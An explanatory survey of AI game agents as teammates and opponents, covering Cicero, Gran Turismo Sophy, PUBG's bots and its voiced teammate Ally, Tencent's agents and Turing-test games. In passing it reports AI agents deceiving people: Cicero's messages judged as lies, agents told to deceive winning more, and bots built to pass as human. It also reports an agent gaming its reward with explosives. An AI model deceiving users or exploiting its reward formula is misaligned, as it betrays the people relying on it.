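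People in the study marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, against 7.1% of messages from other people, although the program used to detect broken commitments found that Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. The program was not very reliable, since only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real. People were also poor judges, spotting only 5 of the 45 lies that other humans told them.

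People also lied more often to Cicero. They marked as lies 273 of their messages to it, or about 5.3%, and 45 of their messages to other humans, or about 2.0%. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead give 3.7% and 0.6%, because they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. Their method makes the rate for Cicero about six times as high, rather than less than three times, because people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more freely because they thought Cicero would not hold a grudge. Players may also have lied to it because it was winning.

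In a more recent laboratory study, people conceded little when negotiating with AI. For *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 40 students and staff at their university play 82 games of simplified conquest, with three agents based on language models as opponents in each game. The researchers then had agents play from the same starting positions. People promised an opponent support in about 6 deals out of 100, while agents made about 38 such promises per 100 deals. People won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for a typical agent in the same position. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the typical agent kept 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was clearly more reliable, keeping 77.7%. Because every opponent was an AI, the study cannot show whether people would have been more generous to other people.

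Negotiation mattered more in this game than in games between copies of Cicero. The researchers had simplified the map so that players would depend less on tactics. When they barred an agent from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. How much we can learn about cooperation from a winning record therefore depends on the game as well as the agent.

### Why a stronger agent can be a worse teammate

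In self-play, an agent learns by playing against or alongside copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in finite two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods are mathematically guaranteed to reach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, however strangely the opponent plays.

The guarantee does not hold when players need to cooperate. For example, suppose two players meeting in a corridor score 1 if both keep to their own left or both to their own right, and 0 if they collide. An agent that trains with copies of itself may settle on always keeping left, which scores 1 with every copy. But if people keep right 90% of the time, the same agent scores only 0.1 on average with them. An agent that picks a side at random averages 0.5 with both its copies and people, so it cooperates much better with people despite scoring lower in training.

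More training does not help, because the first agent already has a perfect score and its training contains no information about what people do. Bakhtin and colleagues found the same in a version of Diplomacy without conversation, where an agent trained by self-play was superhuman when the game had two opposing sides but did poorly among several human players because it did not follow their customs. For the same reason, Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked agents did worse with people after training only with AI partners. For Cicero, Meta used self-play with a penalty for straying too far from the way people play.

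An agent that understands its human partner's customs may still be unpleasant to play with, because it is rewarded only for the result and the person wanted other things from the game too. Tencent's researchers worked on both problems in Honor of Kings, a popular five-against-five phone game similar to Dota 2.

In 2023, Gao and colleagues at Tencent published a study of communication between people and agents in the game. Teammates exchanged short commands that specified where to go, what to do and for how long, so people could see what the agent proposed to do. The agent estimated the value of each command and carried out the one it rated highest, which meant it could decline a person's plan if it rated the plan poorly. In tests with real players, the agents worked reasonably well with people of different skill levels and in teams with different numbers of humans.

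A second Tencent study, in 2024, changed the reward itself. Gao and colleagues started from the complaint that agents built to win can take over the game and leave their human teammates with little to do. They treated a good experience as progress towards goals that players have besides winning, and rewarded the agent for what they called human gain:

human gain = what the person achieved − what the person would have achieved anyway

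Subtracting the second term keeps the agent from earning credit just for being on a team with good players. If players who score 10 on some goal with an ordinary agent score 13 with the new one, the gain is 3, and training reinforces whatever the new agent did to help. If a player is an expert who would have scored 13 with any partner, the gain is zero.

Participants achieved more of their goals with the retrained agent and preferred it as a teammate. Tencent arranged these matches for research, so they are laboratory studies using a commercial game and do not show what ordinary customers would choose. They do provide a way to measure how winning differs from being a good partner. The method depends on the developers picking the right goals, and players who want something that isn't on the list get no help with it.

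Agents sometimes win more often by being worse partners. When O'Neill and colleagues instructed their agents to deceive opponents when necessary, the win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Anyone choosing between the two versions by win rate would pick the less trustworthy one.

### Gran Turismo Sophy and racing manners

Racing makes the conflict easy to see, because a driver can gain places by ramming the car in front. Human racing has rules against this, but they leave a lot to the judgement of stewards, who assign blame after a crash. But a reward formula has to use something a computer can calculate at every moment.

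In a 2022 paper in *Nature*, Wurman and colleagues at Sony described how they trained an agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. They rewarded it for progress along the track and for overtaking, and penalized it for leaving the course or hitting a wall. To teach it etiquette, they also penalized any collision, whoever caused it, and added further penalties for running into the back of another car and for collisions that counted as unsporting. They had to compromise on the size of these penalties, because an agent can profit from barging if they are too small and may give way whenever another car comes near if they are too large.

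Sony released Sophy to owners of Gran Turismo 7 as a temporary mode in early 2023 and made it a permanent part of the game that November. The company presents it as a fast and fair opponent for players of all levels. To check this description against players' behaviour, one would want race logs that show how often people hit Sophy compared with human rivals, how often they hit it on purpose, and whether they kept racing it after the novelty wore off.

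In July 2026, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, turned this fixed compromise into something a user can adjust. They split the reward into two parts:

reward = task reward + θ₁ × style 1 + θ₂ × style 2 + …

The task reward stays the same, and each θ sets how much one style matters. During training, the program tries many settings and gives the agent the current values as input, so a single agent learns a range of behaviour. A user can then change the settings without retraining the agent.

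Their Gran Turismo agent has five such styles: overtaking, defending, saving tyres, saving fuel and aggressiveness. The aggressiveness settings depart slightly from the formula by changing the size of a zone around other cars in which the agent loses reward. A larger zone should keep the agent further from them. A player could now, in principle, choose before each race what the 2022 designers had to decide once for everybody.

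Capobianco and colleagues also measured how much performance an agent loses when it plays in a particular style. Saving as much fuel or tyre as possible let the car go up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but made it two to three seconds slower per lap. In Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game in which the agent fights robot animals, its win rate fell from nearly 100% to about 40% as the researchers pushed it harder to fight hand to hand. Users can see these trade-offs and decide whether to accept them, which they can't do with an agent that can only play to win.

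The agent still does what the formula rewards, which may differ from what the user meant. One style in Horizon Forbidden West rewarded removing parts from enemy machines. The formula counted both detached and destroyed parts, so the agent learned to use explosives, which often blew off several at once. Capobianco and colleagues call this strategy crude. Similarly, an agent set to drive politely might keep its distance from other cars but block them at every corner. Capobianco and colleagues reported no tests with human players, who would probably be the first to notice such problems.

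## AI players that people cannot tell from humans in PUBG

In 2020, the developer of PUBG: Battlegrounds added AI players that beginners could beat, whereas OpenAI and Sony had trained their agents to beat good players. In PUBG, dozens of people fight on one map until a single player or team is left. By the game's third year, newcomers were often dying without hitting anyone. The AI players, or bots, came to consoles in April and, as NDTV (2020) reported, to everyone on PCs on 20 May. The game did not label them during matches.

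According to PUBG's *Update 7.2*, the patch notes for the PC release, the bots played only as opponents and never joined human teams, even to fill empty places. Any cooperation in the 2020 data was therefore between people. The game's talking AI teammate of 2026, by contrast, fights on the player's side.

### Scripted bots

In *PUBG Adds Bots to Matches on Console*, Birch quotes a letter in which the developer explained the bots to players. Designers marked the areas of each map where bots could walk, and the program found the shortest route within them. The bots' bullets followed the game's normal physics, so people could dodge them, and the bots' accuracy depended on range. Analysts also studied what real players carried at each stage of a match and gave the bots similar equipment targets, such as submachine guns early on and long-range rifles later.

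Data from human players shaped the bots, but analysts and designers turned it into rules by hand. Video Games Chronicle's *PUBG Season 7 introduces bots on consoles* reports that the developer intended to apply machine learning to them later. The main study of the bots describes them as having "learning capabilities", but the source it cites for this, TechRaptor's *PUBG Update 7.1 Adds Bots To Public Games To Balance Skill Gap* (2020), describes the same hand-made rules and doesn't mention learning. The bots were therefore scripted at launch. The developer may have added some machine learning over the following months, but none of these accounts shows that it did.

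The bots were also weaker than their publicity suggests. The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* describes them as just a little worse than the average human. At launch, however, they could not jump, lean round corners or throw grenades. They eliminated opponents from an average distance of 2.7 metres in the game's units, which was shorter than the average for 92.5% of the people in the study.

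### The 2026 study

Yang, Wang and Qiu treated the update as a natural experiment in *Interlopers or Catalysts?* (*Information Systems Research*, 2026). They had records of 3,798 PC players over 36 weeks, from December 2019 to early August 2020.

The comparison group was players who had only human-only matches after the update. Everyone else counted as affected from the week they first met a bot, which varied by player. The difference-in-differences estimate controlled for each player's usual level of play and for weekly changes common to all players.

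George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) gives the main results as percentages. The absolute changes come from the *Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"*.

| Weekly outcome | Estimated change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | +16.7% | +0.25 games |
| Time played | +49.3% | +2.5 minutes |
| Games with friends | +8.8% | +0.13 games |
| Time with friends | +27.7% | +1.5 minutes |

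The logs did not list anyone's friends, so the researchers inferred friendship from repeated team-ups.

Playing time rose by about 54% in the less skilled half of players and about 44% in the more skilled half, with skill judged by the difficulty of each person's earlier matches. People who had previously preferred random teammates shifted more towards playing with friends than other people did.

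A 49% increase in play can amount to only 2.5 extra minutes a week because most people in the sample hardly played. Before the update, those who later met bots averaged about three minutes a week, including the many weeks when they did not play. Those weeks also make the percentages unstable, because the main analysis uses logarithms and zero has no logarithm. A common workaround is to add one to every value, but this distorts percentages when typical values are well below one. With a method that handles zeros directly, the estimated increase in games played was 78.1% instead of 16.7%, and for games with friends it was 82.9% instead of 8.8%. Nearly all the estimates are in the same direction, but "50% more play" is not a precise measurement.

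### Whether the bots caused the increase

Several checks support the researchers' interpretation. In the weeks before people first met a bot, the share of their games played with friends followed the same trend as the comparison group's. When the researchers compared only people with similar earlier habits, playing time still increased by 45%. Waiting times did not change significantly, so shorter queues can't explain the increase.

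The comparison group is a bigger problem. Update 7.2 introduced bots to normal matches and, on the same day, a new Ranked mode without any. Many people in the comparison group may have met no bots because they chose Ranked, and others because they hardly played after the update. Someone who plays 20 normal matches is much more likely to meet a bot than someone who plays one. Meeting bots could therefore be partly a result of playing a lot, as well as a cause of it.

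Yang and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that people's earlier habits did not consistently predict who would meet bots or when, but it is impossible to tell from those habits who was about to lose interest. The timing of the effect also raises doubts. In the first week with bots, the share of games that people played with friends jumped by 33 percentage points, and over the next eight weeks it stayed 8 to 11 points above the earlier level. Part of that jump follows from how the first week is defined, because people have to play to meet a bot, while in many of the earlier weeks they did not play at all.

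The researchers also estimated how strong a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to undo their results. The increase in playing time remained statistically significant if an unmeasured trait made one player's odds of meeting bots 1.7 times those of a similar player, but not 1.8 times. Enthusiasm for the game in the summer of 2020 could plausibly have changed the odds that much.

The pandemic also began during the study. The weekly adjustment removes any change that affected everybody equally. When the researchers replaced it with the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases in the United States, the estimated increase in playing time fell from about 49% to 28%. The size of the effect therefore depends on the adjustment, though the second version is not clearly better, because national case counts are a crude substitute for everything else that changed from week to week.

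The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that the bots increased play, but weaker evidence of how much. A randomized trial would have been more convincing, and the developer could have run one by withholding the bots from some players for a month.

### From easier wins to teamwork

Yang and colleagues suggest that the bots worked by raising people's confidence. The bots were weak, so beginners won more fights. Because the bots passed for human, beginners took these wins as proof of their own skill, which raised their self-efficacy, or belief in their own ability. They also felt able to contribute to a team, so they were more willing to join friends.

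The researchers tested this with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the remainder. Game logs do not record players' beliefs, so the researchers used behaviour as a proxy. They used the average distance at which a player eliminated opponents for self-efficacy, and assists, in which a player wounds an opponent whom a teammate finishes off, for responsibility towards the team.

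One of their analyses concerns churn, the probability that a player leaves the game. For each route, the calculation multiplies the change in the stand-in after people met bots by the link between that stand-in and churn:

through elimination distance: 0.324 × (−0.268) = −0.087

through assists: 0.034 × (−0.494) = −0.017

everything else: −0.119

The total effect is −0.223, meaning less churn. Elimination distance accounts for about 39% of it and assists for 8%, which leaves more than half unexplained by either.

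The division is only valid if nothing else affects both the stand-in and churn. Random exposure to bots would not guarantee this, because it would not make shooting well or helping teammates random. Somebody with more free time in June might practise more, shoot better and stay longer, and the longer stay would appear in the analysis as an effect of confidence. Weeks without play are another problem. The churn analysis covers all 136,728 player-weeks, but average match length, which exists only for weeks with play, is available for just 50,353. The researchers therefore appear to have entered zero distance and zero assists for the empty weeks. If so, part of the link arises because people who are not playing are more likely to have left.

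Elimination distance is also an uncertain measure of skill in matches with bots. The researchers avoided counting eliminations in their main analysis because beating a bot takes little skill. But hitting one from far away may not take much either, since bots can't jump or lean behind cover.

Ten interviews provide some direct evidence about beliefs. The researchers asked whether people would be more inclined to continue after several matches with eliminations or after several without any, and all ten interviewees chose the matches with eliminations. This fits the confidence theory, but people would give the same answer if they just enjoyed winning. In the published summary, the researchers are suitably cautious, writing that the bots' design "can allow" people to read success as a sign of competence. In an earlier abstract of *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, they went further and said the results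 revealed that beating bots can significantly boost confidence.

### Whether any weak opponent would have done

If easier wins were enough, weak human opponents or clearly labelled bots would have worked just as well. The study can't exclude this, because no group faced either. Yang told George Mason University that wins over an obviously artificial opponent might feel less valuable, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

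Some interviewees, however, described benefits of playing in matches with AI players. One liked to join these matches after a bad run, to score easy kills and regain confidence. Another felt more relaxed in them because AI players were generally easier to beat. Both said they usually could not identify the AI players during play, but they knew the matches contained them, so their confidence apparently did not depend on believing that everyone they killed was human.

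It is also uncertain how well the bots passed as human. The researchers relied on what interviewees told them and did not ask anyone to guess which opponents were bots. Players could also find out from the records after a match. In *PUBG*, an article for the games site MeinMMO, Horn called the bots "wooden dummies" after trying them on Google's Stadia service and found that beating them spoiled the game. He was an experienced player, and beginners may have noticed less.

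Even if labels made no difference, the developer could not have replaced the bots with weak human players, because every elimination would then have come at another person's expense. If 60 people fight until one is left, they share 59 eliminations, slightly less than one each, and a beginner can get more only if someone else gets fewer. If 30 of the 60 are instead bots that rarely hit anyone, the other 30 share nearly all of the 59 eliminations, or about two each. Good matchmaking could have kept beginners away from veterans, but it could not have raised the average number of eliminations per person.

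A better test would randomly assign beginners to labelled bots, unlabelled bots of the same strength, or human opponents close to their own level. If both kinds of bot increased play equally, the disguise would be unnecessary. The test would also show whether the extra team play was just a side effect of winning. People who had met bots and then moved to human-only matches still played about 36% more than the comparison group, but spent only about 3% more time with friends. If the bots had given people lasting confidence as teammates, the increase in time with friends would probably have been larger.

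### Telling people that a partner is an AI

Laboratory studies can vary what people believe about a partner while keeping the partner the same. In *Choosing human team-mates* (2011), 40 people played a cooperative game twice, once with a teammate they knew was an AI and once with a teammate they believed was human. Both teammates were AIs that behaved in essentially the same way, but people strongly preferred the supposed human and reported more enjoyment and more cooperation in those games. The difference therefore came from what people believed about the teammate.

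Telling people that they face an AI can also change how they behave. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, cites an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) in which people cooperated less with a cooperative bot once they knew it was a bot. The review uses the term "machine penalty" for the general pattern of people cooperating less with a partner they know is artificial. It also concludes that AI has no consistent effect on cooperation across the literature.

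Newer experiments show that the penalty is not inevitable. When Anwar and Georgalos let people chat before every round of a prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated with a chatbot at least as much as with another person, even though they knew which they were facing. Knowing this did change how they cooperated. They tended to reciprocate a human's cooperation or defection, but to cooperate with the AI whatever it did. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, the group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but whether a partner was labelled human or AI did not.

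These results are more compatible than they seem. People rely on a label when they know nothing else about a partner, but it matters less once the partner has made a promise and kept it. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the AI opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so people soon had better evidence than a label. The 2011 experiment is harder to explain this way, since its participants played full games with both teammates and still preferred the one they believed was human. But people's enjoyment of a game depends partly on whom they think they are playing with, while in the prisoner's dilemma they are paid for points.

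PUBG's developer announced that normal matches contained bots, hid which players were bots during play, and let people check afterwards. Meta, by contrast, did not tell Cicero's opponents that an AI was playing. None of the laboratory experiments tested partial disclosure like PUBG's, and all of them involved partners whose choices helped or hurt the participant. People may care less about whether an enemy they have just shot was human.

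### Human or Not and later Turing tests

Disclosure makes little difference if people can spot an AI anyway. Alan Turing's 1950 test measures whether they can do so in a text conversation. The largest version was an online game that AI21 Labs released in 2023. Players chatted with a stranger for two minutes, in messages of up to 100 characters, and then guessed whether the stranger was a human or a bot. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played the game in its first month and held over 10 million conversations.

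| Partner | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Human | 73% |
| Bot | 60% |
| All games | 68% |

Players therefore mistook a bot for a human in 40% of games and recognised a real human in 73%. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but were often wrong.

The designers built the bots to cause those mistakes. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4, and each had a name, a job and a personality. Some misspelled words, some knew the local weather, and some left the conversation if a player offended them. Human players also pretended to be bots, which lowered the 73%. The game required no registration, so nobody knows much about the players. The figures show how people did in a popular guessing game with the models of 2023, and are out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

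AI has done much better in controlled tests since then. Jones and Bergen had 284 people take part in a version closer to Turing's original. As *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes it, an interrogator talked to a human and an AI side by side for five minutes and decided which was the human. Random guessing would pick the AI half the time. According to *Who are you?* (2026), interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when the researchers had given it a persona to play. The result depended strongly on the researchers' instructions to the model.

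Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, reduced that dependence by having the model write its own instructions. They ran the test in Finnish in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected people to do better than in English because the model had probably seen much less everyday Finnish. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

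Thirty-six games are too few for the final verdicts to rule out a moderate ability to spot the AI. The judgements people made after each question are more informative. Of these, 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided. The researchers matched the length of the AI's answers to the human's, which removed one possible clue.

Passing as human has been harder for machines in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (February 2026), people listened to recorded dialogues and judged whether one of the speakers was human, and they could still usually recognise the machines. Text and speech both give people far more evidence than PUBG does, where an opponent may be visible for only a few seconds before one player dies. But the bots of 2020 were far cruder than a modern language model, and a player might recognise one just by watching it fail to jump a fence.

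Judges in the Finnish test did worst when they relied on style, such as slang or a missing comma, and were then wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about personal experience or probed the known weaknesses of language models. Jannai and colleagues had found the same problem with style three years earlier. Their players identified the bot in 60% of all conversations with bots, but in only 54.7% of the about 26,000 where somebody mentioned spelling. Many players had assumed that only humans make typing errors, but the designers had told the bots to make some.

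## PUBG Ally and other AI teammates that take spoken orders

On 17 June 2026, six years after PUBG gained its unlabelled AI opponents, KRAFTON began a two-week public beta of an AI teammate that talks. The technology is called PUBG Ally, and GamesBeat gives the character's name as Ella. The beta paired each player with the AI on Sanhok, one of the game's maps. According to TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs*, the opposing teams were also pairs of one human and one AI.

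Ally has to work out what its partner wants from a few spoken words, sometimes during a gunfight, whereas OpenAI Five only had to win and took no instructions from its human teammates.

### From spoken words to action

Ally uses three models that run on the player's own computer. One turns speech into text, a small language model decides what to say and do, and the third turns text back into speech. KRAFTON's staff explained to NVIDIA, which supplied the first two, how a request passes through the system:

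1. The player speaks, and the speech model writes out the words.
2. The language model picks what it needs to know about the match and looks it up with "observation tools". Separate tools cover Ally's own condition, the teammate, nearby items and the fighting. Each returns a line or two of plain text from the game's own data, such as which gun Ally is carrying, how many bullets are left and whether it is inside the safe zone.
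3. The language model produces a reply, an action or both.
4. The third model speaks the reply. The action goes to a behaviour tree, a program that checks a set of conditions and selects the matching behaviour.
5. The behaviour tree carries out the action. It also handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions to danger without waiting for the language model.

Events in the match can start the same process, so Ally sometimes speaks or acts without a request.

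If a player asks for a rifle scope just as an enemy opens fire, the language model may still be checking for scopes nearby while the behaviour tree already has the AI teammate shooting back. KRAFTON's staff compare the behaviour tree to people's fast, instinctive reactions and the language model to slower, deliberate thought. They put a lot of engineering work into deciding which layer should handle each task.

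The split makes Ally quick, but two programs now control one character. In Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*, Lee Kang-wook, KRAFTON's chief AI officer, says the hardest technical problem was stopping Ally's speech and actions from conflicting. To the player, a teammate that says "on my way" and then stays behind a wall has broken its word, even if the behaviour tree kept it there for a good reason.

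KRAFTON also tried larger language models on remote servers, but their answers often came too late for a live fight. It chose a smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, and compressed it to fit in the graphics memory that PUBG leaves free, so Ally could run on graphics cards with 8 GB of memory. In tests, players valued the fast responses, and KRAFTON considered speed more important for Ally than broad reasoning ability.

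Because the model is so small, KRAFTON limited Ally to one map, Sanhok, and one mode. The developers sorted the game's items into those Ally can use, those it can only recognise and those that don't exist in this mode. They gave this information to a larger "teacher" model, along with Sanhok's landmarks and a description of what Ally can do. The teacher produced example responses, and KRAFTON trained the small model to imitate them. In some examples, Ally looks up facts about weapons or admits that a request is beyond its abilities.

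The teacher also showed the small model how to check the state of the match again instead of relying on what it had read a few turns earlier, since Ally may have had 24 bullets when the player last asked and none now. But the model can't use its tools to look up why the player wants to go to the river, or whether "wait" means for five seconds or until the next order, because the game doesn't record those things. The model has to infer them from the conversation.

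### Tens of thousands of matches in internet cafés

KRAFTON rented entire internet cafés and recruited more than 1,000 PUBG players to find out how people would talk to such a teammate. Inven Global reports that these players played about 40,000 matches with development versions of Ally, while Luo and colleagues report nearly 39,000 recorded sessions. Players therefore averaged up to about 40 matches each, enough to get past the novelty and form habits.

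KRAFTON kept installing improved versions while the players were still testing, which probably gave it better data than a single large recording session would have. People adjust their requests to what they think a partner can do. If an early version ignored complicated orders, testers would soon have stopped giving them, and the recordings would have contained mostly simple ones. A better version would encourage people to ask for more, and KRAFTON could then train the next version on those requests.

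The café matches fall between laboratory study and field evidence. The players were customers of a commercial game, but KRAFTON had recruited them and controlled the setting, and they knew they were testing a product. Lee said the arrangement suited people who wanted to try an AI teammate before its release, so the testers were probably more enthusiastic about AI teammates than the average PUBG player.

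KRAFTON told beta players that Ally would not learn from them as they played, and required them to accept a separate notice before using it.

### What players asked for and what Ally remembered

Players could talk to Ally about where to go, what to pick up and how to fight. Many used short commands, slang, abbreviations and local names for places on the map. KRAFTON studied how PUBG players talk in English, Korean and Chinese, and had language experts check the results.

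During a match, Ally stores what the player has recently said and what has just happened. Between matches, it keeps a profile of the player and a record of earlier games. The profile covers the player's name, preferred weapons, favourite landing places and any personal details they have mentioned. The record includes results and notable moments.

In the first match, one tester asked Ally to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle. From the next match onwards, Ally looked for one without being asked. Another player gave their name once and heard Ally use it in the following match. Several others said Ally brought up their preferred weapons and landing places on its own. KRAFTON's staff say these moments made players treat Ally as a lasting teammate rather than a helper for one match.

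The Beryl example worked because the player presumably wanted the rifle every time. Someone else might ask for one only because they had already found ammunition for it, and then be annoyed to receive Beryls for the next ten matches. Slaps in Black & White were ambiguous in the same way, but a player can tell Ally "only this time", and Ally can ask which they meant. But KRAFTON chose which comments to repeat, and none describes Ally remembering something the player wanted it to forget.

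Less is publicly known about Ally's failures. KRAFTON's staff told NVIDIA that feedback had shown them where Ally failed, but gave no examples in the interview. Inven Global wrote that the beta still had to establish whether Ally reacts naturally in combat and whether delays or mistakes in speech recognition interrupt play. TechRadar's writer was unimpressed at launch.

KRAFTON could answer part of this from logs, without a survey. When a player repeats an order within a few seconds, the first attempt probably failed. But a player who talks constantly in the first match and hardly at all in the fifth may have given up on being understood, or may have learned that Ally manages well enough alone, so KRAFTON would still need to ask some players why they went quiet.

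### The survey result

Luo and colleagues report that positive answers to a survey question about recommending Ally exceeded negative ones by 25.1 percentage points. This result is favourable, but it does not show how many people were neutral. If nobody was neutral, players were divided, with about 62.6% positive and 37.4% negative. If nobody was negative, most players were indifferent, with only 25.1% positive and the rest neutral.

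Selection bias is also a problem, because everyone who could judge Ally had chosen to play with it. People who dislike talking to a computer, or who play PUBG to be with their friends, were less likely to try it.

The result also doesn't show what people were comparing Ally with. A player might recommend it because it was better than playing alone, because it was less trouble than a random stranger, or because a talking teammate was new. GamesBeat points out that human strangers in this kind of game often wander off and leave their partners exposed, so Ally could be a better teammate than a stranger and still be worse than a friend.

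### How testers' rankings differed from KRAFTON's score

During development, KRAFTON needed to know which of several versions of Ally was the best teammate. Automatic checks could show whether Ally used its tools properly and whether its words matched its actions, but not how good a teammate it was overall. The team therefore measured various aspects of Ally's speech and behaviour, weighted each by its supposed importance, and added them into a single score.

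Inven Global reports that testers then ranked the versions in a significantly different order than the team had predicted. KRAFTON responded by releasing several versions with each update, collecting feedback and repeatedly changing the weights until they reflected what players cared about.

A simple invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose two versions receive marks out of ten for speech and for action:

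| Version | Speech | Action | Score with weights of 60% and 40% | Score with weights of 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 9 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Practical | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

The developers think conversation matters most, so they use the first pair of weights and expect the talkative version to win. The testers prefer the practical version, which scores higher with the second pair of weights, although neither version has changed.

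New weights can't fix every mistake. A third version might score 5 for speech and 4 for action, yet be the testers' favorite because it always comes back to revive them. Since it scores lower than the other two on both measures, no positive weights could rank it first. The developers would have to realize that they had failed to measure something, and they couldn't use a formula to find out what. KRAFTON's surveys and free-form comments could have helped, because players can mention qualities that nobody had thought to measure.

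With ten measures and only a few versions, many sets of weights would reproduce the rankings already collected from testers, including some that made no sense. The revised score therefore needs to be tested on how well it predicts people's ranking of the next version. Repeated rounds gave KRAFTON the chance to check this, but neither interview includes details of how accurate the predictions became.

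The case is useful evidence on whether designers can specify a goal in advance. KRAFTON's staff knew their own game well, and the AI teammate only had to be a good partner for one person on one map. The staff still misjudged how much different qualities would matter to players. They told NVIDIA that each round of testing taught them more about good teammates than "any amount of upfront design could".

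Writing down goals can still be useful. KRAFTON kept its score and changed the weights, which suggests that many of the original measures were worth having. The difficulty was deciding beforehand how to trade one quality against another.

KRAFTON discovered its mistake because testers could play several versions and say which they liked. Developers lose that check when users see only one version or when harm takes months to appear. After a few matches, players can judge whether a teammate is helpful and pleasant, but they are less able to judge whether it has made them worse at playing with other people or whether they will tire of its jokes.

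### Other evidence that scores miss good teamwork

Laboratory studies have found similar mismatches between a team's score and how people rate their AI teammate. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), which introduces a competitive team game for testing AI, cites an experiment with the card game Hanabi in which people rated a trained teammate far below a rule-based one, although their scores with the two did not differ. This does not mean people dislike trained partners in general, since other trained agents have earned better teamwork ratings than rule-based ones.

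The game in *MARL-BattleGrounds* also shows how an agent can win without much teamwork. The winner of its first season controlled five characters with copies of one network, each deciding separately. Good players use their characters' strongest abilities together to force a kill, but the winning agent did so no more often than random timing would produce. A human expert who controlled all five characters coordinated 89% of these abilities with a teammate's, compared with about 60% expected by chance, and won all three games against the agent. The expert had designed the game, so this was a hard test for the agent, but the comparison with random timing doesn't depend on the opponent.

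Scores and preferences can also agree. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played a cooperative game with three AI partners and then ranked them.

| AI partner | Average score | People who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| PIP | 476.0 | 48 |
| GOAT | 370.4 | 8 |
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 10 |

The partner that scored far higher than the others was also the clear favourite. The other two were too close to separate, both in score and in how many people preferred them. Scores may therefore be good enough to identify a much better partner but of little help in choosing between similar ones, as developers must when they compare this week's version with last week's.

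Many researchers test their agents with people late or not at all. Instead, they have the agents play with other programs and rank the agents by the results. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) calls this the field's standard substitute for human partners and notes that researchers rarely check whether the rankings hold with people. It proposes such a check, in which 100 people would each play alone and with four kinds of agent.

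Conversation is also hard to measure. In *Out of sync* (2026), 48 students in 17 teams worked with an AI teammate for five weeks, and the researchers counted certain kinds of words in their conversations. They warn that positive words may not refer to the AI, and that someone who calls it a teammate may not have accepted it as one. A score for Ally based on how friendly the conversation sounds would have the same weakness, because players can say "nice one, partner" sarcastically.

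### Tencent's F.A.C.U.L. and Ubisoft's Teammates

Tencent built a similar teammate for its shooting game Arena Breakout: Infinite and published more detailed figures on how well it followed orders. Players of shooting games usually command AI companions through hotkeys or a command wheel, a circular menu with options such as "attack" and "retreat". *F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can handle requests such as "take cover behind that tree", which are hard to fit on a wheel because they refer to particular objects.

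F.A.C.U.L. first uses a small, fast language model to split each order into actions and targets. If the model's confidence is high, the game carries out the result. If not, a larger model interprets the order by writing a short program from ready-made functions such as "move" and "open door". A behaviour tree then performs the actions, as in Ally.

For this to work, the small model must be unsure when it ought to be. Wei and colleagues trained it on orders it could handle and on orders it could not. For the first group, training rewarded the right answer. For the second, it rewarded uncertainty, measured as

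uncertainty = −Σ p log p,

where each p is the probability the model gives to one possible answer. With two possible answers, a 50–50 split has an uncertainty of about 0.69, while a 99–1 split has only about 0.06. The training therefore discouraged the model from making a confident guess about an order it did not understand, such as one that relied on something said earlier.

The system must also work out which object the player means. It compares the player's description with labels and pictures of nearby objects, then considers their distance and direction. In one illustration, the object that best matches the description is too far away and another is close but in the wrong direction, so the system chooses a third that fits all three criteria reasonably well.

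To test F.A.C.U.L., the researchers collected 2,550 spoken commands from 100 sessions. Players gave a thumbs-up when the AI did what they wanted and a thumbs-down when it did not. At least two annotators, who each played shooting games for more than six hours a week, reviewed the failures and supplied the correct action.

| System tested on the 2,550 commands | Correct interpretations |
|---|---|
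| Small model alone | 74.9% |
| Small model, with 402 uncertain commands passed to the larger one | 88.6% |
| Larger model for every command | 90.8% |

With the search for objects included, the full system was right 87.2% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to respond. A version that used the slower methods throughout was right 89.2% of the time, but could handle less than a quarter as many commands per second. Tencent accepted the lower accuracy for a system that would be much cheaper to run for large numbers of players.

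An accuracy of 87.2% means about 326 failures, or slightly more than three per session. This figure counts every failure equally, although walking to the wrong tree may be harmless and throwing a grenade into the wrong room can end the match. Players also tend to stop giving orders that never work, so the recorded commands may leave out some of the things they most wanted the AI to do.

The test also treats the system's action as the correct answer for a command if the player gave it a thumbs-up. But an order such as "cover me" can have several good responses, so a different system could lose a point for choosing another. More importantly, the test measures obedience, so an AI that follows a foolish order into an ambush gets full marks, although a good human teammate might have objected.

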